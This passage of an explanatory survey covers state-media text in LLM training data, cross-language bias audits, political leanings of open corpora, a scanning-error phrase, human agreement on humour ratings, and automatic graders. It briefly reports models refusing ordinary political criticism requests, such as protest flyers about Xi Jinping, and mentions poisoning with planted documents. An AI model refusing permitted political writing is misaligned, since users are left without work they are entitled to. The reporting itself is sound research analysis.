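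China was the main case, partly because its central government scripts some newspaper articles, which researchers can then track. Waight and colleagues used 530,694 articles that followed such scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They call both "state-coordinated media". They looked for the same wording in the about 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training corpus drawn from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages.

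To compare two documents, they counted every sequence of five words in each and computed

similarity = Σ a(s) b(s) / √( Σ a(s)² × Σ b(s)² ),

where a(s) and b(s) are the numbers of times that sequence s occurs in the two documents. If each document has 100 different sequences and they share 20, the similarity is 20/100 = 0.2, which was the threshold for a match. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs with similarities between 0.2 and 0.3. One saw signs of copying in 85.6% of them and the other in 94.8%.

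About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the name. For documents about football or the weather, it was close to the overall rate. Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site, so blocking those sites would have missed most of them.

Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' summary for general readers, describes state-produced news as 41 times more common than Chinese-language Wikipedia. That figure compares pages whose text matches state-produced news with pages hosted by Wikipedia, so it leaves out copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. When Waight and colleagues used text matching for both, the ratio was still large, at 12.

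A match shows shared wording, but not that a whole page is propaganda. Most matched pages overlapped with state media only in places, and many were collections of unrelated items. Standard official phrases can also produce matches between articles about different events. The count can't measure censorship, because an article that censors kept from publication leaves no text to find.

### Phrases that commercial models complete

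CulturaX may differ from the text that OpenAI and Anthropic used. To test the companies' models directly, Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated media from the rest of CulturaX, and about 1,000 phrases typical of the rest. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and let it continue. A phrase counted as memorised if the model's ending differed from the real one by fewer than about four characters in ten.

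Five models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, and completed the general phrases no more often. The state phrases were harder to predict word by word, so the models probably hadn't just guessed them.

This is good evidence that the wording was somewhere in the models' training text. The percentages don't estimate how much state media that text contained, because the researchers chose the phrases most likely to be memorised. A memorised phrase also doesn't reveal a model's slant, because the model could have learned a slogan from a foreign newspaper that quoted it critically.

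### Adding state media to an open model

The next experiment tested whether such text could change a model's answers. Waight and colleagues used Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta trained on very little Chinese text. They made several versions by continuing its pretraining, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years, or general web pages that didn't match state media. Every version then received the same instruction training in English. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a version without the extra pretraining.

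After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answer in Chinese was more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. Unscripted news articles and general web pages also made answers more favourable, but less so. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 general web pages both answered yes. The version trained on 64,000 unscripted news articles answered no and described a hybrid system. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country and cited "people's democracy", a term the Communist Party uses.

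The 80% figure is the share of answers that became more favourable and doesn't measure how much they changed. The experiment also probably exaggerates the effect of state media in ordinary pretraining, because Llama was trained on the Chinese articles last, and later examples tend to influence a model more than earlier ones. A commercial developer would mix these articles with trillions of other tokens. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1, but they present it as evidence that the mechanism is plausible, not as a simulation of commercial training.

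The effect was strongest for questions in Chinese. It carried over to Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share some tokens with Chinese. If commercial models had learned from state media in the same way, their answers about China should also be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

### The same question in two languages

Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. Nine research assistants then chose the answer in each pair that was more favourable to its subject. They read both answers in the same language and didn't know which one had been translated. They chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for other questions, which is close to chance. GPT-3.5 was therefore not more positive about everything in Chinese.

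The researchers then used language models as judges to cover more models. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable to China in 68.8% of pairs for Claude 3 Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

The researchers' own questions may have been unlike those people really ask, so they repeated the comparison with questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that users had typed into ChatGPT or posted on two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The answers were again more favourable in Chinese.

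A gap between a model's answers in Chinese and English doesn't show that a government caused it. People who write in Chinese may describe China more warmly than people who write in English, even when no official tells them to. The gap also doesn't show which answer is slanted, since English-language writing about China could be unduly harsh.

If state control contributes to the gap, the gap should be larger in countries with tighter control. Waight and colleagues tested this in 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, such as Vietnam, Turkmenistan and Norway. They asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries in English and in the national language, and compared the answers with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index. The less free a country's press, the more favourable the answers in its national language were relative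 to those in English. The trend did not appear when questions in the same languages were about the United States or China, so it wasn't because some languages produce more favourable answers in general.

This result is a correlation across countries. Besides press freedom, the countries may differ in wealth, in how much text they have online, and in how well a model writes their language. Any of these could affect the comparison.

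### Combining the evidence

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each result could have a more harmless explanation, but they argue that a single explanation fits all of them. National pride among Chinese writers could produce the gap between Chinese and English, but it doesn't easily explain why scripted articles moved Llama further than other Chinese news on similar events. National pride would also have to be stronger in countries with less press freedom to account for the results across 37 countries. Developers could have trained their models to be polite about governments, but that would explain the pattern only if the politeness varied by language in line with press freedom.

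This reasoning supports state influence more strongly than any single study does. But the studies aren't fully independent. Several use the same political questions and rely on language models as judges, so a flaw in either could distort several results in the same direction. To check the judges, the researchers corrected one set of results using human labels, and the correction made little difference. The studies best support the claims that state media is in web corpora and that it can shift a model's answers. They provide weaker evidence on how much of the gap in commercial models comes from state media, and none of the six estimates that share.

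### The replication on newer models

By the time the paper finished almost a year and a half of review, companies had retired most of the models it studied. The researchers therefore repeated several studies on newer models and published the results on a companion website. *Model Audit* (2026), a page on that site, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine described Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Messing, one of the researchers, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers across 38 countries, apparently the original 37 plus China.

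Comparing a model's answers in two languages can miss a slant that is equally strong in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was more favourable to China in Chinese than in English in only 59% of pairs, because its English answers were already strongly favourable. *Cross-Model Audit* (2026) compares different models in the same language and ranks V4 Pro as the most favourable to China in both languages, with odds of winning a comparison about 40 times those of an average model.

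The newer models also completed many more of the state phrases. This is unsurprising, since larger models generally memorise more, but *Memorization Evidence* (2026) describes changes to the test that may explain part of the increase. The newer models were explicitly told to continue the text without comment, and they could write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the older ones. The new scoring method also searched the whole output for the best match, so a longer output gave it more chances to find one. Comparing state phrases with general phrases within each model avoids most of this problem, and the newer models still completed state phrases at least as often as general ones.

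Unlike the paper, the replication drops any question that a model refused in either language. According to *Cross-National Audit* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions about the 37 countries and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%. Their scores therefore cover different sets of questions, and those missing for DeepSeek may be the most sensitive.

### Political content in open corpora

When developers publish their training text, researchers can measure its political leaning directly. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025, later revised) does this for three open models whose training texts barely overlap. The researchers took large random samples from each corpus and used two language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 95% of the pretraining documents were neutral, mostly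 because they weren't about politics.

They also measured stances on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. For a corpus, the stance on an issue is

stance = (S − O) / (S + O),

where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O the number that oppose it. With 30 documents in favour and 10 against, the stance is 0.5. To measure the models' stances, Ceron and colleagues asked whether they agreed with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. They varied the wording and repeated each question, collecting 2,160 answers per statement. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the stances of each text and those of the model trained on it.

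| Training text | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio | Correlation with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |
| OLMo 3, example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| OLMo 3, preference data | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

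Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, and the true imbalance could be larger because the classifier missed more left-leaning documents. When tested on news articles that people had already labelled, it correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents was highest in the post-training data, though political documents were rarer there. OLMo 3 already leaned left on the issues before post-training.

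The correlations are weaker evidence that a corpus predicts its model's politics than they appear, because each is based on only eight issues. The one for Pythia isn't statistically significant, partly because the model gave so many invalid answers. A more basic problem is that the stances in different pretraining corpora are nearly the same, with an average correlation of 0.96, so Falcon's answers would probably fit Pythia's corpus about as well as its own. To show that a model gets its stances from its particular corpus, researchers would need corpora with different stances. Ceron and colleagues describe their correlations as "associative rather than causal".

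They also avoid calling the imbalance a bias that needs correcting. No ground truth determines the right ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents, and equal numbers would not guarantee accurate or fair answers. The measurements are useful mainly because they let people see what a model learned from, which isn't possible with GPT or Claude.

### A nonsense phrase from a bad scan

Some errors are distinctive enough for researchers to trace to a particular page, unlike a political slant, which involves so many documents that no single one matters much. In 2022 a Russian chemist who looks for fraudulent research noticed the term "vegetative electron microscopy", which describes no real technique, in a published paper, according to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* (2025). Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who also investigates fraud,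 found a likely source in a 1959 article printed in two columns. The word "vegetative" in the left column is directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, so software that read straight across the page would have joined them.

Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, identified a second source. Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 used the phrase in English captions and abstracts, probably as a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. These papers appeared before GPT-3 came out in 2020, so the phrase was in the scientific literature before current chatbots existed. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers that contained it. The publisher Elsevier at first defended its use in one of them as short for electron microscopy of vegetative structures,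 but later issued a correction.

Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the phrase by giving them excerpts from the 1950s papers and checking how they continued. GPT-2 and BERT did not produce the phrase, but GPT-3 did so consistently. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also produced it. OpenAI had named Common Crawl as a source for GPT-3, so the phrase most likely reached the model through that archive.

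GPT-3 was also more than 100 times larger than GPT-2, which weakens the comparison as evidence about the training data. GPT-2 could have seen the phrase without memorising it. The test also began with text from the original articles, so it doesn't measure how often a model would suggest the technique to a scientist who asked for help with a paper.

The error may persist for the same reason that 250 planted documents were enough in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Billions of correct sentences about microscopes do little to offset one garbled passage if hardly any of them share its context.

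Snoswell and colleagues point out that deleting every document that contains the phrase before training would also remove legitimate references, including their own article explaining that the phrase is nonsense. A filter for the exact words would miss variants such as "vegetative electron microscope", which also occurs in published papers. The model would then learn from any bad copies that got through, without the articles that correct them. The filter would also leave any other phrases that the same scanning error had created, since it catches only errors that somebody has already noticed. Scanning the old journals again with software that recognises columns would fix the cause, at least for this kind of error.

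It is not known whether current models still produce the phrase. The 2025 tests covered models only up to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and the AI Incident Database's entry on the case, *Incident 1044* (2025), adds no later ones. No published test appears to cover the models of 2026. A new test would be harder to interpret because the web now contains many articles about the phrase. Training on those articles could lead a model either to complete the phrase or to avoid it, so neither result would show whether the original scans were still in its corpus.

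### Sources other than pretraining text

A chatbot can also repeat an error that wasn't in its training data. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* (2025) mentions Google's AI advising people to put glue on pizza, which the news site 404 Media traced to a joke on Reddit. The advice came from a feature that summarises search results, so the joke could have come from those results instead of the training data. Many assistants now search the web while answering. Auditors of training data have to switch this off, and outsiders can't always confirm that it is off.

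Other habits come from post-training. Researchers traced one verbal habit, described in a later section, to a reward and not to the corpus. Political caution may have a similar origin. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, reports tests by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions. The board sent requests from Australia asking ten models to write political criticism. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Two other models refused no requests.

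In nearly all of its refusals about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning referred to criminal restrictions or to laws against insulting the monarch. State-coordinated news may have contributed to these refusals, but a simpler possible explanation is that the model learned accurate facts about those laws and went through training that rewards caution about illegal requests. Such a model could refuse without having absorbed any propaganda, so deleting state media from its corpus would not prevent the refusals.

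Developers could also hide the evidence that audits depend on. Waight and colleagues note that a company could remove the gap between answers in different languages by translating every question into English before the model answers it. Chinese users would then get the English answer, but the state media would still be in the training text. Unlike outsiders, the companies could search their own corpora for state-coordinated articles, train two small models that differ only in whether those articles are included, and ask both the same questions.

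## How people judge jokes and other open-ended answers

The research assistants who compared GPT-3.5's answers in two languages had to decide which text was more favourable to its subject. Deciding which of two jokes is funnier is a less definite task, because the person choosing is partly describing their own reaction and nobody can look up the right answer. Researchers therefore ask several people and combine their answers. The combined judgement becomes the label for training or testing a model, so it matters whether it measures something about the joke or only the tastes of the people who happened to answer.

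### Ratings, choices and votes

One method is to rate each joke on a scale. In *JEST* (Toplyn and Amir, 2026), seven people who write jokes for American television rated 80 short texts from 0 (not funny) to 3 (very funny). The writers' average ratings ranged from 0.35 to 1.74, so a 1 from a strict writer and a 2 from a generous one may express the same opinion.

Pairwise choices avoid this problem, because a harsh judge and a generous one can both pick the better of two jokes. But they don't show whether the winning joke is any good. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, collected 2,543 comparisons of machine-written one-liners and let people answer "both good" or "both bad". The researchers had to drop those answers to train a program that predicts the winner.

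To turn choices into a ranking, researchers usually fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each joke or joke-writing system a strength s and assumes that

P(A beats B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

If A has a strength of 3 and B has a strength of 2, A wins 60% of the time. The model assumes one scale of strength fits everyone. Suppose three people rank three jokes A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each person's ranking is consistent, but by two votes to one A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, a result that no set of strengths can reproduce.

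Votes from a website's audience are easy to collect in large numbers, but Tikhonov and Ivanov caution that votes on Reddit also depend on when a joke appeared and how many people saw it. Toplyn and Amir consider the laughter of live audiences the best measure, but testing 80 texts properly would take many performers and many audiences of hundreds of people. Recordings of stand-up shows can't replace such tests, because comedians only perform jokes that they expect to work.

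The wording of the question matters too. Toplyn and Amir asked their writers to predict how typical American adults would react, whereas most studies ask people what they themselves find funnier.

### Agreement beyond chance

If two people give the same answer 55% of the time, that may be no better than tossing coins. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

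The observed disagreement is how often two people differ on the same item. The expected disagreement is how often they would differ if all the answers were shuffled among all the items. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when the answers match no better than shuffled ones. On a rating scale, a gap of three points counts as more disagreement than a gap of one. Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa correct for chance agreement in a similar way.

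In *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) showed three volunteers 60 pairs of jokes about news headlines, without revealing which model wrote which joke. All three agreed on 19 of the pairs (31.7%), compared with the 25% expected if they had voted at random. They split two to one on the other 41 pairs, which means two of the three possible pairings of volunteers disagreed, so the overall disagreement was 41/60 × 2/3 = 45.6%. Shuffled votes would disagree about half the time, which gives an α of about 0.09. This is very low, especially as Ajayi and Mitra had picked these volunteers from 12 candidates partly for how well they agreed on a trial set.

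The paper reports an α of 0.41, but that figure counts a model judge as one of the raters. The way the votes were coded may also have raised it. In a related study, *HumorRank* (2026), Ajayi and Mitra recorded each vote under the name of the winning model instead of as "first joke" or "second joke". With many possible names, shuffled votes seldom match, which raises α. If shuffled votes disagreed 90% of the time, the same choices by the volunteers would give an α of 0.49.

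Unanimous votes can be misleading evidence that people agree about what is funny. *Memes-as-Replies* (2026) had 2,325 crowdworkers judge the funniness of manga panels used as replies. Fleiss' kappa was −0.022, meaning they agreed no more than expected by chance. The paper argues that the votes were still not random noise, because people were unanimous on 20.4% of the items. The published scores suggest five votes per item, and five people choosing between two equally likely answers would be unanimous only 6% of the time. But the figures also imply that about 70% of all votes went to one of the two answers. Five people voting at random in those proportions would be unanimous 17% of the time, so most of the unanimity could have arisen without a shared sense of humour.

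### The ceiling on prediction

Suppose that 6 of 10 people prefer joke A to joke B, so the majority label is A. A perfect predictor of the majority answers A, but it matches a randomly chosen member of the group only 60% of the time, and no predictor that uses only information about the jokes can do better.

In a large population with the same split, two random people agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. This link makes it possible to estimate the ceiling from the agreement rate, a. If every pair of jokes divides people in the same proportion, the best possible accuracy is

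c = [1 + √(2a − 1)] / 2,

which gives 60% when a is 52%. If some pairs divide people more than others, the ceiling is lower than c, but it can't be lower than a, because a predictor that copied a random person would already match others that often.

The HumorGen volunteers agreed with one another 54.4% of the time, so the best possible predictor of their individual votes would have been right roughly 54% to 65% of the time. The model judge matched 52.4% of the votes, nearly as many as another volunteer would have. It matched the majority on 35 of the 60 pairs (58.3%). Coin flips would match the majority on 35 or more pairs about 12% of the time, although Ajayi and Mitra describe the judge's result as well above chance.

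The majority vote of three people is also an unreliable target. If 60% of a population prefers A, a panel of three will favour A only 65% of the time, and a panel of 25 about 85% of the time. Three raters can easily cast the same votes when opinion is evenly split as when one joke is the clear favourite.

A low score is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other. Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026), in *Cards Against LLMs*, used records from an online version of Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which players complete a sentence with the funniest of several cards. In each round, one player had chosen from ten cards. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, chose from the same cards in 4,947 rounds, twice each with the cards in a different order. They matched the player 13% to 18% of the time, compared with 10% for random picks. This is modest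 in absolute terms, as Fettach and colleagues say, but always picking the card that was most popular overall matched only 19.1% of choices, and a program trained on players' past choices matched only 19.8%. Because each round had a single player, nobody knows how often two people would have picked the same card. If they would have agreed about 20% of the time, the models did nearly as well as a person could.

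The models agreed with each other much more often, in 21% to 45% of rounds. Agreement among judges isn't evidence that they are right, because models, like a panel of similar people, may share an irrelevant habit. Most of the models chose cards about bodily functions more often than players did, and all five chose cards about politics and society less often. Some also favoured a particular position in the list. DeepSeek, for example, favoured the third card.

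### What averaging adds

The seven writers in JEST had an α of 0.40, and all seven gave the same rating to only 20% of the texts. Yet Toplyn and Amir report a reliability of 0.82. Both figures are correct, because the second describes the average of all seven ratings. If one rater's reliability is r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k raters as

R = k r / [1 + (k − 1) r].

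With r = 0.40 and k = 7, R is 0.82. This is roughly the correlation to expect between the averages of two panels of seven drawn from the same population. The table applies the formula to the agreement levels found in JEST and HumorGen.

| Number of raters | Reliability if r = 0.40 | Reliability if r = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| 7 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| 25 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
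| 100 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

With enough raters, the average rating can be stable even when individuals hardly agree. Another panel from the same population would then rank the jokes similarly, but the people on either panel may still judge jokes by different standards.

For the official benchmark, Toplyn and Amir kept only the three writers who had spread their ratings most evenly over the scale. The α for these three was 0.68, but because they were selected after the ratings were in, that figure doesn't describe joke writers in general. The selection hardly affected the order of the texts, but it raised the share labeled "very funny" by majority vote from 18% with all seven writers to 35%. Toplyn and Amir preferred the more generous group because they wanted a chatbot that reacts warmly to its user's jokes. That is a reasonable design choice, but the higher share isn't evidence that the jokes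 are funnier.

### The New Yorker's captions

The largest collections of humour ratings come from *The New Yorker*, which publishes a cartoon without a caption every week and invites readers to supply one. Hessel and colleagues' *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022) drew on 14 years of contests, including the editors' choices of finalists and more than 114 million ratings from the public. A later collection has about 250 million ratings. According to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), each caption in it has between a few dozen and a few thousand ratings of "unfunny", "somewhat funny" or "funny". The average rating for a caption with thousands of votes is very stable, at least among the people who vote in this contest.

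*Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could predict the crowd's ranking. Models chose between a caption from the top ten and one ranked between 1,000 and 1,009. Earlier models had chosen the higher-ranked caption about 67% of the time. Correcting errors in the written descriptions of the cartoons raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70% to 73%, and adding a stronger model's explanations of the jokes raised it to 76%. Telling the model to imagine being a particular type of voter made little difference. Training it on the crowd's rankings from 279 contests brought accuracy on 100 other contests to 82.4%.

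Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly lacked knowledge of this crowd's preferences. That is plausible, since a model that could already explain most of the jokes still ranked them poorly. But the training could also have taught the model what makes a caption good for almost anyone. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing the trained model on captions rated by a different crowd.

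The evidence on expert judges conflicts. Zhou and colleagues describe an accuracy of 82.4% as matching human experts, but they also mention an expert accuracy of 90%. Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, tested a single expert caption writer, who correctly answered every question based on the editors' finalists but agreed with the public on only 60% of the pairs in one set and 40% in another. Editors and professionals may share a taste that the voters don't, but one expert answering 15 questions per set is only weak evidence of this.

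### A competition without an answer key

A rater who sees one joke at a time can't tell whether the model wrote it or reproduced it from its training data. According to Tikhonov and Ivanov, Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT for jokes 1,008 times in 2023, and more than 90% of the responses came from the same set of 25 jokes. An old joke can still be funny, so good ratings would not have revealed the repetition.

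In the 2026 humour task at SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, each joke had to include two words that rarely occur together or respond to a given news headline. SemEval's *MWAHAHA* (2025), the task announcement, explains that the organisers would supply no labelled examples, partly because humour is so diverse and jokes are so hard to evaluate. Members of the public and paid raters chose the funnier of two jokes written for the same prompt. According to MWAHAHA's *Results*, the organisers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and gave systems the same rank when the votes didn't clearly favour one over another.

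Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2026) report in *SemEval-2026 Task 1* that their own baseline, Gemini 2.5 Flash with simple prompts, tied for first place in every part of the 37-team competition. Most of the elaborate systems beat it only marginally, if at all. Tikhonov and Ivanov's system, which ranked first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish, used three stronger models to write 50 candidates for each prompt, then selected one with a program trained on human choices. Its English rating was 1041, with a 95% confidence interval from 1009 to 1064. That interval spans 55 points, and on the usual version of this scale, a system rated 55 points above another wins only 58% of their contests.

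The systems may have tied because they were equally funny to everyone, because each appealed strongly to a different half of the voters, or because careless voting hid a real difference. The overall ratings don't show which explanation is right. They also compare the systems only with each other, so they don't show how the jokes would fare against jokes written by people.

### Answers that aren't jokes

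People also disagree about many open-ended answers that aren't jokes. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, such as for a motto for a social media page. For each of 50 requests, 25 people rated each of 15 responses from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of ten pairs of responses, for 31,250 judgements in all. Each item therefore had 25 judgements, whereas items in datasets used to train models often have about three.

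Jiang and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of people who gave each answer. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when people split evenly between two answers. The pairwise judgements mostly had high entropy. For some pairs, people's answers were spread almost evenly across the scale, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. Some of this disagreement may reflect how people use the scale, because two raters who both prefer the first response count as disagreeing if one prefers it strongly and the other weakly.

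The paper's better-known claim is that different models write very similar responses. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes the evidence for that claim, but the three results it examines don't include the human ratings.

People agree more when the differences between responses are larger or more practical. For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI's contractors compared responses to a wide range of requests, and any two of them agreed about 73% of the time. By the formula above, no predictor could have matched their individual choices more than about 84% of the time. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), experienced professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupations, such as legal briefs and nursing care plans, without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. They agreed about 71% of the time, even though an expert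 can point to specific errors in such work, like a missing clause or a wrong dose.

How much people agree about jokes depends on what they are asked to judge. In *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (Loakman, Thorne and Lin, 2025), people scored models' explanations of jokes instead of the jokes themselves. An explanation of a pun is wrong if it misses the double meaning, whether or not the reader laughed. On a sample of 320 explanations, α was 0.57 for accuracy and 0.55 for completeness. When the scores were reduced to pass or fail, the main rater and two others agreed on 80.5% of the verdicts. Both α values are higher than the seven professional writers' 0.40 for funniness, although the two studies used different scales and material.

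### Noise or taste

Suppose half of a group rates joke A at 5 and the other half rates it at 1, while everyone rates joke B at 3. Both jokes average 3. A developer who trains a model on average ratings will treat them as equal, although half the users would love A and nobody would love B.

Raters may disagree about a joke because it has a true funniness that they report with errors, for example when they are tired or miss a reference. The disagreement is then noise, and averaging removes it. But if people really find different things funny, the average depends on the mix of tastes in the group. Adding raters still makes the average more precise, though a group with a different mix would give a different average.

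A single round of judgements can't separate noise from taste. When 60% of people choose A, each person may choose A 60% of the time, or 60% of people may always choose A. The simplest test is to ask the same people again after they have forgotten their answers. They would repeat their choice 52% of the time if the split was all noise, and every time if it was all taste. The HumorGen volunteers and the JEST writers judged each item only once. Fettach and colleagues repeated their rounds with the models but not with the players.

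Another test is whether a person's other answers help to predict their next one, which they could not do if the disagreement were only noise. In JEST, the correlation between two writers' ratings ranged from 0.24 to 0.77, so some writers agreed with each other much more than with the rest. The lowest correlations involved very strict writers, who gave so many zeros that their ratings hardly distinguished one text from another, so the range may partly reflect strictness rather than taste.

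Tikhonov and Ivanov provide more direct evidence. Their program compares two jokes on 17 features, such as wordplay, dark humour and a clear punchline, and learns from human choices how much weight to give each feature. They trained it in turn on Reddit votes, judgements by paid raters, and judgements by visitors to their own website. The table shows how often each version predicted the human choice, with 50% expected from guessing.

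| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on paid raters | Tested on website visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Paid raters | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Website visitors | 61% | 61% | 77% |

The version trained on Reddit votes was the most accurate at predicting its own group's judgments and almost useless at predicting the other groups'. If everyone were reporting the same true funniness with errors, what it learned should have carried over. The other two versions did carry over to some extent, and a clear punchline and a broken expectation helped a joke in all three groups, which suggests that the groups share some basic tastes and differ in others. However, the comparison is imperfect because the three groups judged different jokes, and the Reddit version may have learned what gets a post noticed there. Having several groups judge the same jokes would remove the first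 problem.

Age, politics or nationality might explain some of the differences. Meaney argued in *Crossing the Line* (2020) that researchers should record these facts about raters instead of averaging over everyone. Fettach and colleagues looked for demographic differences among 824 players and found no substantial ones, but they had too few players to detect small effects. They also measured only how often the models matched each group, which could miss differences in taste because two groups with opposite tastes could both match a model 15% of the time.

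For a SemEval task, Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2021) had 20 people aged 18 to 70 rate each of 10,000 texts, and asked competitors to predict which texts would divide the raters. This was harder than telling jokes from other texts. Much of the disagreement may have been chance, or predicting it may require information about the raters that isn't in the text.

The evidence shows that some disagreement about jokes reflects taste rather than noise, but not how much. The share probably differs between a panel of professionals and a crowd of strangers who vote in a few seconds.

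### When people agree

How well people agree depends on the jokes as much as on the people. In a simple model,

r = variance between jokes / (variance between jokes + variance between people judging the same joke).

If both variances are 1, r is 0.5. If the same people judge a narrower set of jokes, with a variance of 0.1, r falls to 0.09, even though the judges are no less careful and their tastes are no more unusual. Many of the HumorGen pairs compare two good systems, which may explain much of the low agreement.

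Studies tend to find more agreement when the answers vary more in quality. For *On the Wings of Imagination* (2026), 20 people rated captions from seven methods whose average scores differed noticeably, and Cohen's kappa was 0.49. The New Yorker pairs are also far apart in rank, and Zhou and colleagues made a harder version of their test by moving the ranks closer together, to 30–39 and 300–309. The caption ranked 1,000th in the original version was still in roughly the top sixth of the 6,000 or more that readers submit each week, so a pair that included one of the worst captions should be even easier to judge.

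Human judgement is most dependable for rejecting bad answers, such as a joke with no punchline, an explanation that misses the pun, or a wedding toast that gets the couple's names wrong. Among the answers that remain, a few people's preferences are weak evidence of what anyone else would choose.

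## How well automatic graders stand in for people

Developers compare models on thousands of prompts and can't ask 25 people about every answer, so programs do most of the grading. The oldest of these programs count the words an answer shares with one that somebody has already written. Newer ones are language models, called model judges when they grade other models' output. A model judge can recognise a good answer in unfamiliar wording, but it needs some basis for judging what makes an answer good.

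### Counting shared words

Researchers in translation and summarisation have long graded outputs by their overlap with a reference answer, a sample good answer for comparison. BLEU, introduced for translation in 2002, is usually

BLEU = B × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4),

where pₙ is the share of the output's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and B is a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference. ROUGE, introduced for summaries in 2004, mostly works in the other direction. ROUGE-1 recall, for example, is the share of the reference's words that occur in the output.

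Suppose the reference is the joke "I used to be a banker, but I lost interest".

| Output | BLEU | ROUGE-1 recall |
|---|---|---|
| I used to be a banker, but I lost money | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Old bankers never die, they just lose interest | 0 | 0.10 |

The first output has nine of the reference's ten words but no pun. The second makes the same pun as the reference but shares only the word "interest" with it. Measuring word overlap works better for translation, where the original sentence limits what a good output can contain.

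*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites earlier research in which exact matching and word overlap missed many correct answers, even when the answers were short and factual. Longer answers vary more in wording. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, uses model judges instead because two sound solutions to a case can express equivalent legal analysis in very different words.

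### Grading with an answer key

A model judge gets a prompt containing the question, the answer and some instructions, and writes a verdict. If the prompt also contains a correct reference answer, the judge only has to decide whether the two answers agree.

In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) measured how much this helps. They used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as what the median efficiency of a group of devices was, and computed the true answers from 45,441 experimental records. Six systems answered every question, and 20.4% of the 4,530 answers were right. The table shows how well three judges' verdicts agreed with the truth, measured by Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for chance agreement.

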